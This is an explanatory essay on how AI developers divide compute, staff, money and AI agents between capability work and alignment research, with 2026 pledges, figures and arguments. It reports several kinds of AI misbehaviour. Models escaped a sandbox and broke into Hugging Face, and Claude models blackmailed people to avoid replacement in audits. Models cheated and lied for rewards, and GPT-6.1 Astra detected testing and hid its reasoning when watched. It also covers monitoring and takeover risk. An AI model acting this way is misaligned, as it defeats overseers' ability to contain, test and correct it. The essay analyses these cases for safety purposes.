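# How much of the AI development effort that could be redirected should go to alignment research?

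## What can be redirected, and what counts as alignment research?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all do some alignment research. They also train stronger models and sell access to their existing ones. These activities use the same chips, money and staff and, lately, the same AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks on their own. A company that wants to do more alignment research this year must either take resources from another activity or give alignment a larger share of new resources.

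Alignment research exists because developers train a language model on text and on rewards for good answers, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A model can pass every test and still act differently in a situation nobody thought to try. In a chatbot this may produce a wrong or offensive reply, but it could do more harm in agents that run for days inside a company's own systems. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models the worst case, a permanent loss of human control over AI, and assumes that the danger rises as AI grows more capable.

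According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), competition gives developers a reason to put most of their human and AI labour into building stronger models and fending off competitors. It also leaves safety researchers less time to use each generation of models before the next replaces it. If racing doubles the pace of development, they have half as long.

### Three uses for the same chips

"Compute" means specialised chips in data centres and time on them. Gan sorts a developer's compute into three uses: capability research, which trains stronger models and tries out better training methods; safety research, which makes those models less likely to cause harm; and inference, which is running models for customers to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. Chip time spent on one use is unavailable for the other two. As a starting point, Gan assumes that 50 percent goes to capability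 research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to inference. These are round numbers, and real companies differ from them and from one another.

Capability research involves much more than final training runs. The research group Epoch AI found that the final training run was a small share of research compute spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Frontier developers have many plausible directions to try and must spend heavily on experiments to learn which ideas work at scale. This probably makes capability compute easier to redirect in small amounts, because a company can drop the least promising tenth of its experiments, whereas stopping a large training run halfway wastes most of what the company has spent on it.

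Company accounts do not divide compute neatly into three categories. Anthropic's accounts show what it spends on compute for paying customers, but Gan has to group compute for free users and for the staff's own use of the models with research. Not all safety compute goes to research either. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for US regulation, says safety work needs compute both ahead of time, for experiments, and at runtime, for instance to monitor models more closely while they work. Monitoring a customer's agent happens while the company is serving that customer, and it uses chips that could otherwise have served another customer.

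### Compute, money, staff and AI labour

Redirectable resources are the compute, money, staff time and AI labour that a developer or government could move to another use within the period under discussion. Some of these are much easier to move than others.

Compute looks like the easiest resource to redirect. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic told investors that it runs its compute as "a single, fungible pool" across research, model development, customers and internal use. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists four chip families in that pool, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Software tuned for one family may need rework before it runs well on another. Anthropic also warns that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them badly. Developers also earn money from chips they don't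 control. Customers can reach Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* cautions that the developer may be unable to reassign that capacity to research.

Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments, well before it uses the chips. These commitments fix how much capacity the company will have and pay for, but mostly leave it free to choose what to run. The total amount of compute is therefore hard to change in the short run, but how it is divided among uses can change within weeks, except for capacity that is promised to customers or is on hardware unsuited to the new use.

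Money, by contrast, can be hard to redirect. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic either could not cancel about 80 percent of that spending or would owe it even if it didn't use the computing. Only the remaining fifth could go to salaries, grants or anything else. Epoch AI has found that compute makes up most of what AI companies spend, so a promise to "spend more on alignment" will in practice mostly be a promise to give alignment researchers more of the chips.

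Outside funders can redirect their money more easily. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy in 2024, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that over 80 percent of the funder's grant money went to human salaries. Cotra expects that in a few years most of it should perhaps go to AI labour instead. But during the most intense phase of AI progress, developers may keep their best models to themselves or charge funders a price that reflects what else they could do with the chips.

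Staff move more slowly, though there is some disagreement about how slowly. Cotra says much AI safety research closely resembles ordinary machine-learning research, so an engineer who has spent years running training experiments could presumably run alignment experiments next month. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives a reason to expect less. Mainstream AI researchers try to show what a system can do and care about average performance, while alignment researchers have to show what nobody can make the system do, even by trying, and care about the worst case. A score of 99.9 percent would be a triumph in mainstream research, but an alignment researcher would be interested in the 0.1 percent that failed. Both points seem right: skill at running experiments carries over, and the habit of distrusting a good result takes longer to learn. Cotra adds that large corporations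 are bad at sudden changes of any kind, and would rather see companies raise the safety share step by step as their models improve than rely on one great jump.

AI labour, the research and engineering that AI agents do, is no longer marginal. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). The main limit on their number is the compute to run them, and redirecting an agent, unlike redirecting a person, takes only new instructions. AI labour can therefore move about as fast as compute does. Cotra describes its possible split as a spectrum. At one end, which Cotra thinks is close to the default, almost all AI labour goes into building more and better AI. At the other end, a full pause, none does.

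Cotra expects agents to do worse the further a task is from software engineering and machine-learning experiments, and to do best where someone can recognise success quickly. That would make them more useful in alignment research for writing code and running experiments than for working out what to test. People also have to read and judge what the agents produce. A company could assign ten thousand agents to alignment research in an afternoon but have only a few dozen researchers able to assess the results.

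### Where alignment research begins and ends

Researchers do not agree on what "alignment" covers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says it is commonly defined as the process of making an AI's goals, values and behaviours consistent with what its creators or operators intend. It also notes that scientists still do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. Current research therefore in effect deals only with behaviour, and the working definition narrows to "ensuring that AI behaves as intended."

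That is broad enough to make resources hard to count. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one conception, task reliability, on which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. Aligning a model would then mean making it better at those tasks, so nearly every engineer at an AI company would already be an alignment researcher, and there would be little effort left to redirect.

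Dividing resources requires a narrower definition of alignment research, as work whose results bear on whether a model will do what people intend in cases that nobody has tested or can easily check. Suppose a coding agent sometimes reports that its tests passed when they did not. A product team might adjust the agent until customers stop complaining, which is product-quality work. Another team might ask why the agent misreports, try a change in training, and then look for the same dishonesty in tasks far from the ones it was trained on. The second team is doing alignment research, even if both teams ship the same fix.

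Supporting work is the security, monitoring, evaluation and infrastructure that people need to do, test or apply alignment research. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) draws a similar distinction between "forward" alignment, which seeks safety through training and design, and "backward" alignment, which includes monitoring, adversarial testing and governance controls that limit the harm when training has not fully worked. The borderline cases are in monitoring. Anthropic screens every action its internal agents take before it goes ahead. By Soni's account, the screen blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August 2026, which comes to over 20,000 blocked actions. Blocking an agent that is working against its developers' intentions applies alignment research and belongs with supporting work, but stopping an agent from deleting the wrong folder is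 the sort of precaution that any software company takes. Both use the same chips, and it would be hard to say how much of the cost belongs to each.

Ordinary product safety covers what a company does to keep its current product from harming or embarrassing anyone, such as filtering content, checking ages and banning abusive accounts. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into producing text its developer meant it to withhold, are a borderline case. *The Singapore Consensus* treats them under robustness, a field closely related to alignment. Blocking one jailbreak that is circulating online is product safety, while studying why clever wording defeats the training, and whether any training method can withstand it, is alignment research.

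Some work advances both safety and capability, however carefully one draws the line, and the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two. Anthropic counts compute that advances both equally as capability work, which makes its published safety share conservative. A company that counted such compute as safety work could report a larger share without changing how it uses its compute.

### Full and partial allocation

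Full allocation means putting all redirectable resources into alignment research and supporting work, and partial allocation means putting in only some of them. Both terms cover only redirectable resources, not all of a company's resources. People who argue over whether "everything" should go to alignment often have different totals in mind.

Suppose a company starts with 5 percent of its compute in safety work, as in Gan's starting point, and could redirect another 10 percentage points over the coming year. If it moved all of that to safety work, the share would rise to 15 percent.

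| Percent of all compute | Alignment research and supporting work | Capability research | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 | 50 | 45 |
| Partial allocation: 4 of the 10 points, from customers | 9 | 50 | 41 |
| Full allocation, from customers | 15 | 50 | 35 |
| Full allocation, from capability research | 15 | 40 | 45 |
| The whole company | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The last row describes a company that earns no revenue from its models and is developing no new ones. Under full allocation, the company triples its safety work and leaves 85 percent of its compute where it was.

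Safety's share also depends on whether it is measured against all compute or only research compute. The example company uses 5 percent of all its compute for safety, which is about 9 percent of its research compute, since safety and capability research together take up 55 percent of the total. After a full allocation, safety's share of research compute would be 23 percent if the added compute came from serving customers and 27 percent if it came from capability research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) reports that safety received roughly 6 percent of the company's research compute in one sample week. Safety's share of all the company's compute would be lower.

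Growth in compute makes the shift less disruptive than the table suggests. Gan assumes, as an illustration, that a developer's compute doubles every six months. If the example company went from 5 to 15 percent during one doubling, its safety work would have six times as much compute, and everything else would still have nearly 80 percent more. Chips that have not arrived yet are the easiest to redirect because no team depends on them.

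The figure of 10 points is the least certain part of the example, because it depends on what counts as movable. The company cannot move some of the other 85 points within the year, because the hardware is unsuitable or a cloud partner controls it. It could move others, but would lose customers or fall behind a rival. If the company counts only what it can spare without such losses, full allocation requires very little of it. If it counts everything it could physically reassign, full allocation comes close to the last row of the table. The 10 points fall between these extremes and represent what the company could move in a year while staying in business near the frontier. A law that bound its rivals equally would raise that number, since fear of losing ground is much of the reason the company doesn't move more.

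## How much do AI companies spend on alignment now, and what have they redirected?

AI companies have published few figures on how much of their resources goes to safety. Some give shares of compute and others describe staff, and they are rarely measured against the same total. Most cover safety work as a whole, not just alignment research. The best-known figure comes from a promise OpenAI made in 2023.

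### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. According to Gan, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. People often shorten this, as in a Bloomberg Opinion column, carried by Mint in 2026, that describes a promise to use 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power on safety research. That would have been a much bigger commitment.

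The two versions differ because compute grows. OpenAI pledged a fixed amount, so safety's share would shrink as the company added data centres. If the team had received a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 capacity for all four years, and the company's total compute had doubled every six months, the rate Gan uses as an illustration, the team would have had 5 percent of the total after one year, a little over 1 percent after two, and less than a tenth of 1 percent after four. OpenAI's real growth may have been slower, and "secured" may have included chips on order, which would make the promised amount larger. Still, the share at the end would have been far below 20 percent at any growth rate close to what the industry has seen.

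OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, and both leaders left. When Leike left in May 2024, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given it the promised amount. But a breach is hard to prove because the pledge set a total over four years and no schedule. OpenAI could have given the team very little in the first year and still kept the pledge by 2027. Once the team was gone, nobody outside the company could easily tell what would count as keeping the pledge.

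### What Anthropic's 6 and 12 percent measure

Anthropic estimated in its September 2026 report that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in the week of 13 to 20 July. Safety made up about 12 percent of the research that AI itself carried out that week.

Press reports have muddled these figures. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6 to 12 percent of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. That suggests a single range measured against all of Anthropic's computing, but Soni, Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* all describe shares of two different totals, both covering only research. "Monitoring" is also too narrow, since Anthropic measures the oversight of its agents separately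 from how it divides its compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes the 12 percent as the share of research compute used by AI-driven work, which is probably a misreading, given the other three accounts.

If AI-driven research is a subset of all research, as the labels suggest, the two numbers imply that safety received less than 6 percent of the compute that people directed themselves. For instance, if AI-driven work had used a quarter of research compute, safety would have received 4 percent of the rest. Safety's share may be smaller there because people still plan the largest training experiments, which use a great deal of compute and are mostly capability work.

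Safety research has an even smaller share of Anthropic's total compute. Gan calculates from the company's accounts that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 to 38 percent of compute spending. If it accounted for that much and the rest went to research, safety research received about 4 percent of the total. The true share could be lower, because the rest also includes use by free users and staff, or higher, because Anthropic's estimate excludes work that serves safety and capability equally.

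A single week is also a small sample. A large training run would lower safety's share of compute until the run ended, even if nobody's priorities had changed. Anthropic says it will publish the measurements regularly, which should help. It chose to measure compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). Anthropic also expects its numbers to shift if companies agree to slow down together.

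The estimate is currently based on Anthropic's own classification of its workloads. The company plans to let embedded outside evaluators monitor these figures. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the commitment but complains that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

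### OpenAI's pauses and the compute it moved

OpenAI began to redirect resources in the summer of 2026, after a July incident in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a startup that hosts AI models and data. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources towards safety.

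As part of the response, OpenAI introduced new safety monitoring that it says adds about 20 percent in compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The match with the 2023 pledge is a coincidence, and the two figures measure different things. Overhead normally means compute added to the work being monitored. For every 100 chips running a monitored model, another 20 would run the monitors. The monitors would then use a sixth of the combined total, and a smaller share of all OpenAI's compute if some of its workloads go unmonitored. Monitoring is also supporting work, since it can catch a model that misbehaves but doesn't explain why it misbehaves or how to train one that doesn't.

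The figure closest to a true redirection came in September, when Mark Chen of OpenAI reportedly told *MIT Technology Review* that the company had moved 5 to 10 percent of its compute from training to safety. The size of that shift depends on whether the percentage refers to all compute or only training compute. Under Gan's starting split, with 50 percent of compute in capability research and 5 percent in safety, moving 5 to 10 percent of all compute would double or triple the safety share, to between 10 and 15 percent. If the figure meant training compute, and training covered all of capability research, safety would rise only to between 7.5 and 10 percent. Either would be a large change for a few months' work. But without knowing OpenAI's earlier safety share, we can't tell whether it now spends a larger share on safety than Anthropic does.

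Since then, OpenAI has also shown restraint, which need not redirect any resources. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes pausing internal training and holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. A company that holds back a finished model loses sales and perhaps some of its lead, but this frees no researchers, and the chips that would have run the new model for customers can run an older one instead.

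The same document does describe new safety work. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools and trains its frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models attack its containment by trying to reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This puts AI labour into supporting work, but OpenAI doesn't say how much.

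### Anthropic's delay and its staff moves

In August, when OpenAI paused some training, Anthropic saw no need to do the same. By 30 November, however, Anthropic had put off pretraining its next generation of models from November to January, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data.

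Anthropic's delay in training its latest model will last at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory. He called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The same article reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay would lose about as much progress as a three-month delay would have in late 2025.

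Anthropic will not lose all of that progress, however. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Postponing the pretraining run frees many chips for six weeks. Anthropic redirects compute if it gives them to alignment researchers, but if they go to the teams testing ideas for the next model, capability research keeps its compute and the January run may even go better as a result. Published accounts of the essay give no figure for where the chips went.

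A company that slows its capability research may not move all the freed compute to safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute. In its hypothetical examples, capability research takes 66 percent of an ordinary company's compute and 20 percent of a deliberately slowed one's. The slowed company spends 51 percent on serving customers, so a good part of the freed compute goes to serving customers instead of safety.

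The staff moves are a clearer case of redirection, because people who were building or running stronger models will now do something else. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, before the essay, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They came mainly from pretraining, reinforcement learning (a later stage, in which a model learns from rewards) and inference. The company is now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical team leaders. This shows that a company can reassign a sizeable group of machine-learning engineers within weeks, but not how long they take to become good at the new work.

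Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says the company is using the extra six weeks from the delay to make the transfers. With no pretraining run to staff, the pretraining team can spare people more easily than it could in the middle of a run. Keeping the transfers in place will be harder in January, when the run starts and its managers want their engineers back. Amodei does not say in his essay, as reported, how long the moves will last.

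It is also unclear how many of the transferred staff will do alignment research, because Mathur gives one total for alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Much of the work Mathur describes is security: restricted computing clusters, more than 18,000 security problems found and fixed, and in-house replacements for outside software. Some of it is alignment work done as part of building the next model. Anthropic is improving its pretraining data and its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, to make the model better aligned. Before using a significant new algorithm in training, it also assesses whether the algorithm would make models less safe or harder to monitor. Engineers on these projects may do much the same daily work as before, but with a different measure of success.

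### Counting safety staff

Headcounts are even scarcer than compute figures. The Bloomberg columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate how many people worked on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI after the companies declined to say. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages. It found 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy, a little over 3 percent of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

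The three companies that responded said the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic said the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of every key team's work rather than a separate department. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said people across the company contributed to safety.

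They have a point, because many researchers at these companies call themselves "member of technical staff" and say nothing online about what they do. Glass.ai could easily miss them even though it looked for such titles. But the estimate may be too high as a count of alignment researchers, because Glass.ai included people who secure AI products and people who try to keep chatbots from harming users' mental health. It also included fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Some of those people may not be employees, so they would be counted in the 373 but not in the 11,000.

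Even if the true number of safety staff were three times the estimate, it would be only about a tenth of the workforce. Anthropic's transfers of more than 100 technical employees would nearly double the safety staff that Glass.ai found there, though the proportional increase is smaller if Anthropic is right that the count was far too low.

### Why the shares cannot be compared directly

Alignment's shares of a company's compute, staff and money can differ widely. For example, a company might have 1,000 equally paid researchers, 100 of them in alignment. Each alignment researcher might use half as much compute as a capability researcher, because some alignment work consists of reading model outputs and thinking about what could go wrong. If the company spends four times as much on research compute as on its researchers' pay, alignment has 10 percent of the researchers, about 5 percent of the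 compute and about 6 percent of the money.

According to Business Today, Anthropic says of its own figures that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment because some safety research depends more on human expertise. Headcount, however, would barely reflect Anthropic's automated monitoring, no matter how much compute it used. Anthropic screens its agents' actions in advance, and a second system reviews what they have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People see only about 50 of these, the most urgent.

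Even among shares of compute, the answer changes with what one counts. Dean and Larsen's example of a company that has not slowed down can show by how much. It uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, 4 percent for other research, 4 percent for classifiers that watch for misuse and 21 percent for customers, including 2 points that also feed back into training. The remaining 7 percent is idle. If all the "other research" is safety research, the same company could report any of these shares:

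| What counts as safety | Measured against | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | All compute | 4% |
| Safety research | All research compute | 6% |
| Safety research and misuse classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Safety research and misuse classifiers | Research compute and classifiers | 11% |

The last figure in the table is almost three times the first, though only the definition changes between rows. A rival that announced 11 percent on the broadest definition might be doing no more alignment work than Anthropic, whose 6 percent uses a narrower one.

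These differences may be too small to explain a large gap. Gan cites a 2024 proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that companies put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. That is a share of money, not compute, and "ethical use" covers more than alignment. But if a company spent four fifths of its research budget on compute, as in the imaginary company, and used 6 percent of that compute for safety, the total would be less than a third even if every researcher worked on safety. Anthropic's exact percentage is uncertain, but it is very unlikely to be close to a third.

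### Has anyone promised a share of AI labour?

Counts of people also leave out AI agents, a growing part of the workforce. Anthropic had roughly 30,000 agents in August, and in July it devoted 12 percent of its AI-driven research compute to safety. If the same share of agents worked on safety, about 3,600 would have been doing so, thirty times the number of safety staff Glass.ai found at the company. This is only a rough estimate, since some agents use far more compute than others.

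OpenAI reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). This ratio compares amounts of work, while Anthropic counts agents running at the same moment, so we can't tell from these figures which company relies on agents more. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry slowdown on the day the company reported the 3.1 figure.

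As of early December 2026, no leading company appears to have publicly promised to give alignment research a fixed share of its future AI labour. OpenAI's November statement requires a safety review before a model can move to the next stage of development, but does not specify what the company's agents should work on.

Anthropic has come closest, with a rule that delays one use of its new models. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will try waiting 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Work on alignment, safety or security is exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. For up to two weeks, safety researchers can therefore use the company's best model while capability researchers use the previous one.

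The effect depends on how often Anthropic trains such models. If it trains one every three months, the restriction would apply about 15 percent of the time. Capability research could continue with older agents during those two weeks, and Anthropic has not said that it will give safety teams more compute to run the new ones. If they can't get enough compute, a two-week head start will help them little. Amodei wants legislation to set a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, for every company whose new model is significantly more capable. A company that trained such a model every three months would then keep its newest one out of capability research for most or all of the time before it trained the next.

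## What is the case for putting everything redirectable into alignment?

Even after this year's transfers, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says it puts everything it can spare into alignment research and supporting work. The argument that they should do so has four premises: a serious failure would be irreversible, alignment lags behind capability, more resources would still raise the chance of success, and the other uses of those resources can wait. Each premise faces a serious objection, and someone could accept all four and still want to redirect only some of the resources.

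### Could developers recover from a failure?

After a plane crash, an airline can ground its fleet while engineers look for the fault. Developers may not get that chance if they lose control of AI that is better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion, because the AI could stop anyone from switching it off or retraining it. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Paul Christiano helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

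In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith argues that refusing to slow down means accepting extinction in any future where survival requires more time for alignment work than the default pace allows. One can deny that such futures are realistic, but anyone who accepts that they are needs a plan for them. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes for himself.

The best objection comes from Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a safety researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and still recover, because each new model is expensive, improves slowly during training and is only somewhat better than the last. He expects no model to suddenly become strong enough to defeat everyone, so people can fix one model's faults in the next. Others have also become less worried. In January 2026 David Dalrymple,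 a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent.

The July break-in at Hugging Face partly fits Garriga-Alonso's account, since OpenAI's agents got out of hand, people noticed, and the company changed how it works. But Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, lacking mainly the ambition to take over fully and a view of humans as obstacles. People can learn from such a failure only while they can still detect and stop it. Dario Amodei, also quoted in Transformer, expects serious problems to become especially likely as AI goes from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because it then has many more ways to hide what it is doing. People could probably recover from early failures but probably not from a late one, and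 nobody knows how much they will learn about the late one from the early ones. Even a 5 percent risk of extinction would justify a great deal of spending.

Irreversibility is a reason to lower the risk, but research is only one way to do that. Herd and cousin_it debated whether money and effort should go to alignment or to slowing AI in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026), and each persuaded the other on many points. Carlsmith supports significant efforts to slow down but thinks giving up technical work for them would be a mistake, even if alignment turns out to be difficult.

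### Is alignment really behind?

The strongest evidence that it isn't comes from *Alignment is not solved* (2026) by Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team. Anthropic tests its models with automated audits, in which an AI agent tries to make a model misbehave by putting it in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it can avoid only by harming people. A separate model then judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released that May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5. The remedies were simple. Earlier models had often been willing to blackmail people to avoid being replaced, but such behaviour nearly vanished from the audits after Anthropic added some training data aimed at it.

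Models became more capable over the same months, so alignment doesn't automatically get worse as capability rises. But *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that although models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, they haven't improved enough to match the higher stakes. For example, if a new model misbehaves half as often per task but does ten times as many tasks, it will misbehave five times as often in total.

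Leike describes recent progress as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what models do. He considers aligning superhuman models an unsolved problem. His colleague Evan Hubinger likewise thinks most current models are pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones, as he writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025).

Leike was also writing in January, before the summer's incidents. By November, Christiano was arguing that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes the safety tests of OpenAI's model Astra. About half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, and it wrote out much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone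 was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

A model that recognises an audit may behave well only while it is being audited. Leike estimated that in 2025 this accounted for little of the improvement in Anthropic's models, though he could not speak for other companies' models. If Astra is typical of newer models, developers have fallen behind both in making models safe and in knowing whether they are safe. That strengthens the case for alignment research and for supporting work equally.

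### Would more resources still help?

Anthropic has shown that AI agents can do at least some alignment research. In one experiment, agents looked for ways to train a model out of ten common failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their methods improved the model's safety scores without making it less capable. The best method also passed a separate audit of long conversations, worked on a model 4.5 times larger and did better than ideas from experienced researchers. A company could presumably run more of these agents as soon as it gave them more chips.

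Nobody can measure how much such work lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, believes the risk is "very elastic to how much people try", according to Transformer. He thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring existential risk from misalignment down to 7 percent. In Gan's model, extra safety compute cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is smaller. But Gan assumes that safety research produces knowledge that lowers the risk, so the figures show only how much extra compute might achieve if that is true.

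More labour may not solve some problems. *Alignment is not solved* reports that Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to supervise AI on "hard fuzzy tasks", where people struggle to say what a good answer is. It made little progress and doesn't really know why. Alignment research is itself such a task. A commenter on the essay adds that science corrects itself because different researchers make different mistakes, whereas many copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. According to Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety*, some people are more pessimistic and think AI labour will be unhelpful or unsafe until humans make a radical advance in alignment. If they are right, giving AI agents more compute would achieve very little.

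Leike replies that researchers don't need to automate everything. They can already measure progress in several areas, such as how well safeguards withstand automated attacks. Where judgement is hard to automate, they can let AI try many ideas, keep the promising ones and repeat the best experiments many times. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff rather than lose their AI assistants and coding tools. More AI labour therefore very probably helps with the measurable part of alignment research. It is less certain whether it helps with the part that matters most for superhuman models, and how soon returns will diminish.

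### Can the other uses wait?

Rodriguez points out that if companies stopped building more powerful AI tomorrow, people could keep using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do today. Businesses and scientists have barely begun to exploit existing models. On this view, delaying capability research does little harm because its benefits will still be available later.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the strongest reason to think that waiting would do great harm. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might prevent most of those deaths. In Bostrom's simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average, but would have about 1,400 if superintelligence cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching immediately would then raise their life expectancy as long as the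 chance that superintelligence killed everyone was below 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 years is roughly 40 years. When Bostrom allows safety to improve with time, waiting is often better, but usually for no more than a few years.

Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist, while Carlsmith gives great weight to future generations, for whom a few years' delay matters far less than extinction. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at roughly 0.1 percent. He concludes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misalignment by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count. He thinks a reduction of that size would be quite easy to achieve for at least the first few years.

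Redirecting a small pool of resources would cause a much shorter delay. Suppose the example company from earlier takes its 10 points from capability research, which falls from 50 to 40 percent of its compute, while its total compute doubles every six months. Its capability research would then run about two months behind schedule. If superintelligence also came two months late, about 10 million people would die in the meantime, or one in 800 of those alive. Counting only existing people, as Bostrom does, the shift would have to cut the risk of a fatal catastrophe by about an eighth of a percentage point to make up for those deaths, provided that no rival built superintelligence first. That is a small reduction to expect from tripling safety work.

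### Cotra's window for redirecting AI labour

The timing of a delay matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to become superintelligent and before they deploy it widely. For weeks or months, researchers could study that system and use it in their work, and then progress would slow. In his models, the best choice is often to reach that point quickly and pause there.

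Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, identified a similar moment in an interview with 80,000 Hours in October 2025. Her argument starts when AI has fully or almost fully automated AI research at the leading company. Progress expected to take 10 to 30 years might then take a year or two, or even six months. At the start of that period, AI might speed up research enormously without being able to overpower its developers, but by the end it might be able to. Cotra wants society to redirect as much AI labour as possible before then from further AI development to protection. Early systems would help people control and align the next generation, which would help with the one after that.

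Cotra thinks people have often used a dangerous technology to protect against itself, though the idea sounds circular. Cars helped criminals get away and helped the police catch them, and computers made hacking possible but also let people automate the search for security flaws. She says people picture a new technology's dangers in more detail than the defences it will make possible. AI that can automate AI research could also help developers improve it at any protective work it still does badly. Cotra also hopes for a pause when AI reaches this point, and redirecting the labour gives people something useful to do during it.

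Besides alignment research, the protective work Cotra wants AI to do includes finding and patching software flaws before attackers use them, developing defences against engineered pandemics and helping governments reach agreements. Her argument therefore supports putting everything redirectable into protective work as a whole, not into alignment research alone, although she calls alignment the foundation of everything else.

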